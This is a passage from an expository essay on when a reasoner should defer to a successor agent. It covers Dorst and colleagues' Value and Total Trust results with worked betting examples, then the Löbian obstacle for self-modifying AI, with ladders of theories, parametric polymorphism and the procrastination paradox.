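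P values the modest expert in the table. At even odds, the expert picks the right side in both worlds and wins 1. If a ticket that pays $1 if a is true costs $0.85, P would decline it, but the expert would buy it if a is true, gaining $0.15, and decline it if b is true. P therefore expects to gain $0.075 by letting the expert choose. If the ticket costs $0.15, P and the expert would both buy it in either world, so P neither gains nor loses by handing over the decision. The expert's probabilities are closer to the truth than P's in both worlds, so P has no reason to keep any decision for itself.

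But P does not satisfy Reflection, because conditional on Q = Q_a, P is certain of a, while Q_a gives a only 0.9. Even the expectation identity fails, since P(a) is 0.5, while P's expectation of Q(a) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. P should let its successor make the decisions even though it expects the successor to be, on average, more confident of a than P is now.

### Bets at a fixed price

This looks like an opportunity for the bookmaker who exploits agents that violate the expectation identity. The bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on a from the agent for $0.50 and charges the agent $0.55 for a certificate that will pay Q(a) dollars. Tomorrow the bookmaker sells the ticket back for Q(a) dollars. The agent loses $0.05 in every world.

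Dorst and colleagues respond that in the last trade the bookmaker offers different options in different worlds, rather than a single bet. The agent buys the ticket for $0.90 if a is true and for $0.20 if b is true. If the successor were instead offered the single option "Buy the ticket at whatever price equals Q(a)", it would gain $0.10 if a is true and lose $0.20 if b is true. Under Q_b, the expected value of this option is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.20 = −$0.14, so the successor would decline. It agrees to pay $0.20 only if it fails to infer from the price that b is true and the ticket is worthless.

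Timothy Williamson and Nilanjan Das have shown that an agent can lose money in this way through many modest changes of opinion, including some that satisfy Value. Dorst and colleagues are inclined to think that such losses do not demonstrate irrationality, though they say the issue deserves more discussion. They also prove that if P values Q, the bookmaker cannot guarantee the agent a loss with a pair of decisions, one made using P today and one using Q tomorrow, provided that the options do not vary with Q and the agent may always decline to bet. If P does not value Q, some such pair guarantees a loss.

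If other people can see a modest successor's probabilities and use them to set prices, its predecessor should worry about the variable-price bets too, whether or not they demonstrate irrationality.

### Trusting every estimate

P cannot check Value by going through every possible decision, so it would help to have a condition that relates P's opinions to Q's directly. Dorst's starting point was to replace exact agreement with a threshold:

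P(A | Q(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Under this condition, called Simple Trust, P's probability for A, given that Q's is at least t, is also at least t. This avoids the problem in the Imani case, where learning that the expert's figure was exactly 0.5 counted against Imani because it ruled out the higher figure, 1. Learning that the figure is at least 0.5 rules out only lower ones. If the expert's opinions tend to be higher when the proposition is true, this can only count in the proposition's favour.

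Dorst extended the condition to conditional probabilities, proved that it followed from Value, and conjectured that Value followed from it as well. The conjecture was wrong. Husic and Fitelson, two of the authors of the later paper, used a computer to find a counterexample with three worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Q in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
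| Q in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Q in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | 29 | −3 | −13 |

P satisfies the threshold condition for every proposition. For example, Q gives world 1 a probability of at least 0.30 only in worlds 1 and 3. Given that one of these is actual, P's probability of world 1 is 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39. The condition also holds for conditional probabilities. But the successor will accept the bet in the bottom row whichever world is actual, because the bet's expected payoff under Q is 6.9 in world 1, 0.3 in world 2 and 0.6 in world 3. Under P, the expected payoff is −0.26, so a reasoner with these probabilities would decline the bet and would not want the successor to decide.

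The propositions reveal no problem because each one only divides the worlds into two groups. The bet depends on a particular balance between three worlds, and P and Q disagree about that balance. Dorst and colleagues therefore apply the threshold to estimates of any quantity. Write E_P[X] for P's expectation of a quantity X, and E_Q[X] for Q's. P totally trusts Q if, for every X and every number t,

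E_P[X | E_Q[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

Total Trust covers propositions as a special case, since the probability of A is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. In the three-world example, Total Trust fails for the bet because P assigns probability 1 to Q's estimate of the payoff being at least 0.3, but P's own estimate is −0.26.

Applying the condition to −X shows that if P learns that Q's estimate is at most t, P's own estimate must then be at most t. Each of the two conditions concerns a range of possible estimates, so P can satisfy both and still disagree with Q about some of the values within the range. P therefore need not adopt an estimate of exactly t on learning that Q's is exactly t.

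Molinari (2023) notes in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* that P only needs to check the threshold t = 0, because Q's estimate of X is at least t exactly when its estimate of X − t is at least 0. If we think of each quantity as the payoff of a gamble, Total Trust requires P to consider a gamble worth accepting whenever P learns that Q does.

The threshold does not help with the sentence "Q gives this sentence a probability below one half." If Q gives it a probability of at least 0.5, the sentence is false, so P's probability for it given that fact is 0. If P is certain that Q's probability is below 0.5, P must be certain that the sentence is true, which violates the mirror condition. Every successor is therefore an anti-expert about this sentence, and no predecessor can totally trust one. The finite models can avoid the problem only by leaving such sentences out.

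### Why Value and Total Trust are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues' central theorem is that P values Q if and only if P totally trusts Q.

To show that Value implies Total Trust, suppose that Total Trust fails for some quantity X. Then for some t, P's expectation of X, given that Q's estimate is at least t, is below t. Suppose Q can choose between X and a fixed sum s, where s is slightly below t but above both P's conditional expectation and any estimate below t that Q might have. If Q's estimate is at least t, Q will take X, and P's expectation of X in that case is less than s. Otherwise, Q will take the fixed sum. P therefore expects less than s from letting Q choose and would do better to take the fixed sum, so Value fails.

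The converse is less obvious. Suppose that P totally trusts Q but would rather make some decision itself. For each option O, define D_O as the payoff of O minus the payoff of whatever Q will choose. By assumption, P expects D_O to be positive for some option O. Q must also expect this D_O to be positive in at least one world that P considers possible, because if P were certain that Q's estimate was 0 or less, total trust would require P's estimate to be 0 or less as well.

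Across all the options and all the worlds that P considers possible, Q's expectation of D_O has a highest value, m, which it reaches for some option O*. In any world where Q's expectation of D_O* is m, Q must choose O*, because if it preferred another option, its expectation of the difference for that option would be higher than m. But where Q chooses O*, the payoff of O* minus the payoff of Q's choice is zero. So, given that Q's expectation of D_O* is at least m, P's expectation of it is 0, although m is positive. This contradicts Total Trust.

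The argument assumes that Q never has two equally good options, but Dorst and colleagues remove this assumption in an appendix. A successor that is certain of its own probabilities knows what it will choose, so it cannot expect any option to do better than its choice. A modest successor can, because it suspects that Q's probabilities are not the ones it has, though Total Trust limits how strong that suspicion can be.

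### Expecting the successor to be more accurate

People usually delegate decisions because they expect someone else's estimates to be closer to the truth. Whether this is the same as Value depends on how we measure accuracy. A scoring rule gives an estimate a penalty that depends on the true value. It is strictly proper if every reasoner expects a lower penalty from its actual estimate than from any other fixed estimate. Squared error is one example. Dorst and colleagues prove that P totally trusts Q about a quantity if and only if P expects Q's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own under every strictly proper rule.

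Value implies expected accuracy. Suppose the decision is which estimate to publish, and the payoff falls as the penalty rises. Since the rule is proper, Q will publish its own estimate. If P values Q, P must expect Q's estimate to score at least as well as P's own.

For the converse, P must expect Q to do better on all the rules, not just one. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three worlds, to which P assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In world 1, Q's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and in the other two worlds Q is certain of the truth. P expects Q to have a lower squared error on every quantity. For the proposition that world 1 is not actual, for example, P's expected squared error is 0.16 for itself and 0.128 for Q. But if someone offers a $1 ticket on that proposition for $0.30, Q will buy it in every world. P expects this to lose 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70 = $0.10, so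 P would decline the ticket.

Squared error gives equal weight to mistakes at every threshold, so Q's perfect accuracy in worlds 2 and 3 makes up for its mistake in world 1. Other proper rules give some thresholds much more weight than others. In the example that refuted Dorst's conjecture, P and Q disagreed about whether a bet was worth more than 0. If a rule gives thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1 a thousand times as much weight as the rest, P expects a penalty of 1.082 for its own estimate of the bet's value and 1.107 for Q's. Rules that score only the probabilities of propositions would not reveal this difference. Levinstein showed in 2019 that expecting Q to do better on all such rules is equivalent to Simple Trust.

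Molinari gives a shorter proof using Jason Konek's scoring method, which grades a whole distribution at once. A distribution's errors are the gambles that are acceptable under it but will lose money, and those that are unacceptable under it but won't. Its inaccuracy is the total amount at stake in these errors, weighted by how much each gamble matters. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for all sufficiently similar gambles. A score that gives those gambles enough weight will then rank P above Q.

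If some proper rules are unreasonable measures of accuracy, expecting Q to be more accurate by the reasonable ones might not be enough for Value. Some philosophers think squared error is the only reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues take their theorem as some reason to accept many measures, since it would then explain why we let experts decide for us. A predecessor has a more practical reason to accept many measures. Each weighting of thresholds corresponds to a different mix of decisions that its successor might face, and if P can't foresee those decisions, it can't settle on one weighting in advance.

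### How much self-doubt a successor can have

A predecessor can value some modest successors, but no predecessor can value all of them. Dorst and colleagues compare two successors that are almost identical. Both assign worlds 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if world 1 is actual, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if world 3 is actual. They differ only if world 2 is actual. The first successor then assigns 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16, and a predecessor that gives each world a probability of 1/3 values it. The second assigns 6/16, 8/16 and 2/16, and no predecessor can value it.

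A bet that pays 5 in world 1, −1 in world 2 and −10 in world 3 shows why. The second successor's expected payoff is −0.25 in world 1, 0.125 in world 2 and −4 in world 3, so it accepts the bet only in world 2, where the bet loses 1. The first successor declines the bet in all three worlds.

The exact requirement has two parts. First, each distribution that Q might have must be a weighted average of the distribution it would become on learning that it was Q and the other candidates it considers possible. Second, P must be a weighted average of the candidates. The modest expert in the two-world example meets the first condition. Q_a would become certain of a on learning that it was Q, while Q_b assigns a probability of 0.2 to a. Weighting these by 7/8 and 1/8 gives 0.9, which is Q_a's probability for a. A similar average works for Q_b, so any predecessor with P(a) between 0.2 and 0.9 would value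 this expert. The anti-expert fails the first condition because its probability for a in world a is only 0.2, but would have to be an average of 1 and 0.8.

It follows that every version of Q that P considers possible must itself value Q. A successor may doubt that its own probabilities are the best ones, but it must still be willing to let whichever distribution is Q make its decisions. Also, if Q is certain of something, it must be certain that Q is certain of it.

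P can check these conditions without knowing which distribution its successor will have, so Value is compatible with the Vingean principle. But P needs a list of the distributions that Q might have, and an opinion about how each relates to the facts. The theorems also assume that there are finitely many worlds and that Q is coherent in each, so they don't directly cover a successor that is still working out the consequences of what it knows.

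### Trust about a single question

The criteria so far require P to trust Q about everything, including Q's own opinions, and few advisers meet that standard. *Deference Done Better* therefore defines local versions of the criteria, which cover only quantities, or decisions, whose values depend on the answer to a particular question. A local version of Total Trust requires P to satisfy the threshold condition and its mirror image for each of those quantities.

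If Q is certain of its own probabilities, P can value Q about everything only if it satisfies Reflection. This is no longer true when the trust is local. *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, illustrates this with a weather forecaster, Alice, who is certain of her own probabilities and gives one of four forecasts. P's opinions about her are:

| Alice's probability of rain | P's probability that she gives this forecast | P's probability of rain on hearing it |
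|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

P gives rain a probability of 0.4 before hearing Alice's forecast. If P learns that her forecast is 0.75, it raises its probability only to 0.70, because it thinks she is slightly overconfident at that level. So P does not satisfy Reflection. But if P learns only that her forecast is at least 0.75, it raises its probability to 0.75, because her forecasts of 1 are always right and make up for the overconfidence. P would let her decide on any bet about rain, whatever the stakes.

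Suppose a ticket costs $72 and pays $100 if it rains. P would not buy it on its own, but Alice will buy it if her probability of rain is 0.75 or 1. P expects to lose $2 if her probability is 0.75 and to gain $28 if it is 1. P assigns these two cases probabilities of 1/3 and 1/15, so it expects to gain 1/15 × 28 − 1/3 × 2 = $1.20 from letting her decide.

If Alice were any more overconfident in this example, P would expect to lose money at some prices by letting her decide. For instance, if P's probability of rain on hearing 0.75 were 0.69, its probability on hearing "at least 0.75" would be about 0.742. At a price of $74.50, P would then expect to lose about $0.13.

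P's trust in Alice is local, in that it covers bets that depend on rain alone but not bets that also depend on her forecast. A bet from the argument for Reflection shows the difference. Someone offers the same $72 ticket, with a full refund unless Alice's forecast is exactly 0.75. Alice knows when her forecast is 0.75, and will then buy the ticket. P would rather she didn't, because it values the ticket at only $70 in that case. A bet on rain alone has no such refund, so P has to weigh Alice's overconfidence at 0.75 together with her reliability at 1.

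P can do better still by hearing the forecast and deciding for itself. It would then buy the $72 ticket only when Alice's forecast was 1, and would expect 1/15 × 28 = $1.87 instead of $1.20. The gain comes from combining her forecast with what P knows about her overconfidence. Under Reflection, P would have nothing to add. Another reader asked whether P is meant to know more than Alice does about how reliable her forecasts are, and the reply gave a more extreme case. Suppose P gives rain 0.5, and Alice will say either 0.6 or 0.4. If she says 0.6, P will be certain of rain, and if she says 0.4, certain of no rain. P would gladly let her bet on its behalf, but because it considers her massively underconfident, it would do much better to hear her forecast and place the bets itself.

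Local trust therefore justifies letting Q decide rather than having P decide without Q's help. But when P can see Q's forecast before deciding, local trust does not justify ignoring what P knows about Q. If Q makes thousands of decisions a minute, P may not have time to consider each forecast, and must then either delegate to Q or decide without its help.

The theory of local trust is also less complete. The theorem about accuracy holds for a single quantity, so P trusts Alice about rain exactly when it expects her to be at least as accurate about rain on every proper rule. But Dorst and colleagues proved only that local Value implies local Total Trust, and conjectured that local Total Trust always implies local Value.

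### From one successor to the next

Suppose Q will eventually hand over to its own successor, R. If P values Q, and is certain that Q values R, should P value R? The following argument relies only on Dorst and colleagues' definition of Value, though it is not taken from their work.

For any decision, let T be the plan to have R make it. In each world, R would pick some option with a definite payoff there, so T has a definite payoff in each world. This makes T an option under the definition, even if neither P nor Q can predict what R will pick. Let O be any of the original options.

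1. Offer Q a choice between T and O.
2. In every world that P considers possible, Q values R, so E_Q[T] ≥ E_Q[O]. Q can therefore always choose T.
3. P values Q, so P expects at least as much from Q's choice as from O. Since Q's choice is T, E_P[T] ≥ E_P[O].

This holds for every option in every decision, so P values R. Repeating the argument extends the result to any finite chain of successors, even if all of them are modest, but an endless chain raises further problems.

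The conclusion requires finitely many worlds and agents who all share the same goals, since each compares payoffs in the same utilities. Handing over decisions must not itself change the payoffs. Q must value R in every world that P considers possible, and the trust must be exact at every link.

If the trust is only approximate, the possible losses accumulate. Suppose P expects to lose at most a small amount e by letting Q make any decision within some range of stakes, and Q always expects to lose at most e by letting R decide. If Q has to choose between O and T plus a bonus of e, Q can always choose T plus the bonus, and P expects this to be worth at least O minus e. Without the bonus, T may fall short of O by 2e. Over a hundred handovers, the limit on P's expected loss grows to roughly 100e. On the hay farm, reading the barometer was worth 13, so an expected loss of 0.13 at each of a hundred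 handovers could cancel the whole benefit.

The argument also fails for local trust. Suppose P and Q both give rain a probability of 0.4, and P knows that Q's figure won't change. P would let Q make any bet on rain, because Q would make the same choices as P. Q trusts R about rain because R uses a barometer that Q believes to be sound, but P knows that R reads it backwards. Each agent trusts the next about rain, yet P would rather make its own bets than let R make them. The payoff of letting R decide depends on how R's opinions relate to the weather, and P trusts Q only about rain, not about that relationship.

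## Proving that the successor's reasoning is sound

Doubts would not accumulate along a chain of successors if each agent were certain about the next, and the usual way to be certain of something is to prove it. An agent could therefore act only on what it can prove, and hand over only to a successor that it can prove will act well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The Löbian obstacle is that the natural argument for approving a successor fails when the successor reasons in the same way as its predecessor.

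Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, accept that real agents cannot prove much about the weather, but point out that a successor's source code is a mathematical object. They think a self-improving system will probably use formal logic when it needs very high confidence in some property of that code.

### Formal theories

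A formal theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls a theory axiomatizable if there is a mechanical test for whether a sentence is an axiom. A program can then check any proposed proof line by line. Peano arithmetic (PA) is an axiomatizable theory of the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is much stronger and covers nearly all of mathematics. Logicians code sentences and proofs as numbers, so even PA can describe programs and proofs, including its own. For a theory T, let Prov(A) be the sentence "T proves A".

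A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no sufficiently strong consistent theory can prove its own consistency. So PA cannot refute the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Adding that sentence to PA as an axiom therefore produces a theory that is consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false.

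### An agent that checks proofs

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with a fallback policy (a safe default such as doing nothing) and a "suggester" that is clever but not fully trusted. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof, in the agent's theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. The agent can remain uncertain about facts such as the weather, since the proof only concerns expected utility.

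Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback, in expectation, however strange the suggester's ideas are. Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design, the same theory T and a better suggester. The agent needs a proof that this is safe, and the obvious proof copies the designers' own reasoning:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its fallback action or take some action that T proves to be at least as good.
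2. If it takes the fallback action, it does as well as the fallback.
3. If T proves that its action is at least as good as the fallback, then the action is at least as good.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback, whatever it observes.

If the new fallback is also at least as good as the old one, the agent can approve the successor. The argument is consistent with the Vingean principle because it works without specifying the action the successor will take. But step 3 assumes that whatever T proves about these actions is true, and the agent has to prove this within T.

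If the agent already had the successor's proof, it could check the proof and accept the conclusion. It needs step 3 only because it must approve proofs it has not seen.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A, where T is PA or any axiomatizable theory that contains it. *Löb's theorem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that PA cannot prove that it can be trusted about a statement unless it also proves the statement.

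The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then A". Suppose that T proves Prov(A) → A.

1. If T proves L, then T also proves Prov(L), because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. From L and Prov(L) together, T can derive A. T can reproduce this reasoning, so T proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
2. Combining this with the supposition, T proves Prov(L) → A.
3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
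4. T therefore proves Prov(L) too and, by step 2, it proves A.

If A is "0 = 1", then Prov(A) → A means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For the proof-checking agent, let A be the sentence "action a is at least as good as the fallback". Step 3 of the agent's argument requires Prov(A) → A for every action a that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this would also prove A for every such action. Fallenstein and Soares note that the fallback would then be provably the worst of all policies. On the hay farm, T would prove that cutting the hay under a falling barometer, with an expected value of −12.5, is at least as good as leaving it, which is worth 20. So a sound T cannot allow the agent to complete the argument, and any T that does will lead the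 agent to approve anything.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The designers can give the argument because they believe T is sound, but they cannot pass this belief on by adding it to T as an axiom. An axiom stating that the enlarged theory is itself sound would make that theory inconsistent.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code whenever it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares show that the machine has a second problem, which arises because its alternative to a rewrite is to keep running its current code. The machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine using one might approve any plan, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than keeping its current code.

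### Chocolate and successors

A toy problem from the post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* removes utilities and observations. A program X gets either an offer of chocolate or the source code of another program, Y, which it can accept or reject as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program those programs accept does too, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X may consult an oracle that decides whether PA proves a given sentence.

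A winner is easy to write. X can say yes to chocolate and refuse every successor, but then it can never improve. It can accept only exact copies of itself, but then changing one irrelevant line of code would disqualify a successor. A third program uses the criterion we seem to want, accepting Y if PA proves that Y is a winner, but it does not accept itself. To prove that this program is a winner, PA would have to prove that the program never accepts one that refuses chocolate, which means proving that PA contains no proof that such a program is a winner. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, PA would in effect be proving its own consistency.

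In the post's next, weaker test, X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, because the sentence is trivial when Y is X. But it also accepts every other program, including all the losers, which makes X a loser. By the definition of a winner, if X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. So PA can prove that if X accepts Y, the test sentence is true. Since X accepts Y exactly when PA proves the test sentence, PA has proved that the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the sentence, whatever Y is.

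The post's solution is to count handovers. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either. If PA is sound, X is a winner. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Then no program it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two. The same argument shows that X can't lose in three steps, or in any larger number.

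The previous trap no longer works. If X can't lose in n steps and accepts Y, the definitions guarantee only that Y can't lose in n − 1 steps, which is one step short of what the test requires. So PA can't infer the test sentence from the fact that X accepts Y. X still accepts itself, modified versions of itself, and every program that PA proves to be a winner.

One commenter proposed a counterexample, a program Y that runs X to completion and then refuses chocolate. Y always takes longer than X, so it seems to pass the test. The author replied that the test counts handovers, not steps of computation, so Y loses after one handover and fails. If the test counted steps of computation, it would approve any successor that misbehaved slowly enough.

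The author also reports an alternative, emailed by someone named Wei, in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. If PA is sound, X would have accepted every later program in the chain directly, so they all say yes to chocolate. The two solutions are not equivalent, since the author found a program that the step-counting version accepts and Wei's does not.

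Both solutions require a proof in PA only that Y is no worse than X in a certain respect, not that the successor is good. The designers must judge whether X was good, and their judgement rests on the soundness of PA, which PA cannot prove. The problem also omits most of what makes real successors hard to assess, since every program either wins or loses and the oracle answers questions that no computer could always settle.

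### A ladder that runs out

A more direct response to the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. Each theory after T₀ proves that the one below it is sound, and none has to prove its own soundness. An agent that uses T₇ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₆. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, after which it cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

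Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the end. A theory that combines all the numbered ones would prove each of them sound, but its successor would have to use one particular numbered theory, leaving only finitely many further steps. Logicians extend such sequences of theories much further using infinite ordinals, which continue the counting numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the successors would still run out.

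The successors also lose mathematical ability as their theories get weaker. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all hydras. A theory that adds the soundness of PA can prove it for all hydras, because it can show that PA has a proof for each height and infer that all those proofs are correct. A successor that uses the next weaker theory may find proofs much faster than its predecessor, but it can never prove some of its predecessor's conclusions.

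### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a partial repair that lets every successor use the same theory. They called it parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works for any type of data without specifying which. The theory contains a symbol k that stands for some whole number, but no axiom determines which one. Its special axioms state that if k is above zero and the theory proves a sentence about k, then the sentence is true with k − 1 in place of k.

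This theory avoids the contradiction because its axioms are true whatever number k stands for. When k is 0, the special axioms are trivially true. If the axioms are true when k is 5, then everything the theory proves is also true when k is 5. When k is 6, the special axioms are true as long as the theory's results hold for k − 1, which is 5, and we have just seen that they do. The same reasoning works from any number to the next.

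Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that its action is safe for k steps, and the predecessor knows that its successor will follow this rule too. If k is 10, the predecessor can infer from the successor's unseen proof that the successor's action will be safe for nine steps. The remaining step is the handover, which the predecessor can check directly. If k is 0, any action counts as safe for k steps. The predecessor can therefore prove, without knowing k, that handing over is safe for k steps, and the successor can do the same for its own successor.

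The drawback is that the agent cannot tell how long the guarantee lasts. Someone outside the system can take k to be a million and conclude that the chain is safe for a million steps, but the agent cannot, because its theory does not even prove that k is above zero. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory about a number that nothing in its world determines.

### The button that nobody presses

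Another way to avoid running out of theories is to use an infinite sequence in which T₀ proves T₁ sound, T₁ proves T₂ sound, and so on. In the simplest version, T₀ can show that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index by one. Since T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, it proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by adding a condition to each link. Tₙ assumes that Tₙ₊₁ is sound only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, a mechanical check shows that the condition holds, so each theory proves the next one sound. But proving that the condition holds for every n would mean proving that ZFC is consistent, which none of the theories can do, so the index-raising argument fails. The resulting theories are consistent but not sound, since T₀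 proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that a better construction could not remove this defect. They proved that if every theory in an infinite series contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all the theories in the series have only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this result the Procrastination Theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*. The proof assumes that arithmetic can describe the series, which is true of any series that a program could generate.

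A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the ordinary whole numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers plus extra objects larger than all of them. A theory with only nonstandard models is consistent but proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

The theorem's name comes from a story about a button. Imagine an endless line of agents, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, who each get one turn at the button. They all want someone to press it, and none of them cares when. Each agent Aᵢ uses the theory Tᵢ and presses the button unless Tᵢ proves that a later agent will. A₀ can reason as follows:

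1. A₁ will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If A₁ leaves it alone, that is because T₁ proves that some later agent will press it.
3. T₁ is sound, so in that case some later agent will press it.
4. Either way, an agent after A₀ will press the button, so A₀ can leave it alone.

T₀ proves every step, so A₀ does nothing. But A₁ can reason the same way about A₂, and every later agent can do the same about its own successor, so nobody ever presses the button. Yet every theory in the series proves that someone will. This is false of the ordinary numbers, so they are not a model of any of the theories. In a nonstandard model, an agent does press the button, but its position in the line is one of the model's extra objects, which come after every ordinary number.

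In a finite ladder, each agent may leave pressing the button to the next, but the agent at the bottom has no sound successor to rely on, so it presses the button itself. A single agent that uses ZFC throughout also presses it, because it can't prove that its later self will. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination problem in ZFC, and warn that any solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the problem back.

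Parametric polymorphism passes this test if the goal is for someone to press the button within k steps. The theory's results must be true even if k is 0, when the present agent has to press the button itself. The agent therefore can't prove that leaving the button unpressed is acceptable.

### Goals that can wait

The theorem rules out an endless series of sound theories in which each proves the full soundness of the next. It still allows an endless series of sound theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein constructs one in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from the same December 2013 workshop as Yudkowsky's. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus a single axiom, which states that if n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The construction works as long as ZFC is consistent.

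For some goals, it is enough to prove that the next theory is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that its agent's plan will never destroy the world. If this were false, the world would end at some particular time, and in a computable world Tₙ₊₁ could prove that by a finite calculation, contradicting its earlier proof. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can conclude that the world is safe. The same argument fails for "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite calculation can refute that claim when someone might always press the button later.

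Each theory in the series is weaker than the one before, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove itself. But Fallenstein shows that the loss is slight. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise a sum of rewards, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. After ten steps, all later rewards together can add at most 1/1024. A long enough finite calculation will therefore show whether a plan is worse than the fallback if it is, and the argument about destroying the world applies again. Such an agent would also have a reason to press the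 button today, since waiting would halve the reward.

Readers of a later post, *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, questioned whether the button matters. One observed that the agents' reasoning is a recursion without a base case. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, the recursion ends and someone presses the button. Another doubted that agents could really pass the task on forever, and suspected that the mistake was to ask for correct answers to infinite problems. The reply was that a person can see immediately that the button must be pressed now, even in the infinite case, so a formal system that misses this fails to capture some part of good reasoning. According to the same reply, discounting would probably solve the problem, but we may not want it, because an agent that discounts the future will consider a civilisation that lasts for a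 long but finite time almost as good as one that never ends.

The objection about finiteness works well against the literal story, but a deadline only guarantees that someone presses the button before it arrives. If the deadline is a billion steps away and the agents are indifferent to delay, their proofs allow them to wait almost that long.

### What certainty costs

A predecessor does not need a proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. On the hay farm, P did better by handing over as long as the chance of a reversed barometer was below about 0.28. An agent that required proof would have refused at any chance above zero. It would also refuse a successor with a sound theory merely because the successor was its equal. Mathematicians rely on ZFC without a proof that it is consistent, and a predecessor could similarly assign a high probability to the soundness of T and act on that. Demski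 and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he did not prove that such agents would approve their successors.

If T is consistent, neither a proof-based agent nor its successor can use T to prove that T is consistent. The predecessor may be unable to certify the successor's reasoning even if it knows the successor's code completely.

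It is less clear that using probabilities solves the button problem. Each agent can press the button now for a payoff of 1, or leave it to a successor that it expects to get the same payoff. Every agent is therefore willing to hand over, and if they all do, the payoff is 0. The argument that Value passes from one successor to the next covers any finite number of handovers, but an endless chain may never reach a final decision to which that trust could apply. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, fails on the button problem in almost the same way.

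## Probabilities that describe themselves

A predecessor that relies on probabilities instead of proofs must assign probabilities to sentences about its successor's probabilities, and some of these sentences are paradoxical. Let L be the sentence "Q(L) is below 1/2", where Q(L) is the successor's probability for L. Ordinary events can have this form. Suppose every hay farm in a district reads Q's published forecasts. If Q gives a glut of hay a probability below 1/2, the farms all cut, and there is a glut. Otherwise they all hold back, and there isn't. So there will be a glut if and only if Q's probability of one is below 1/2.

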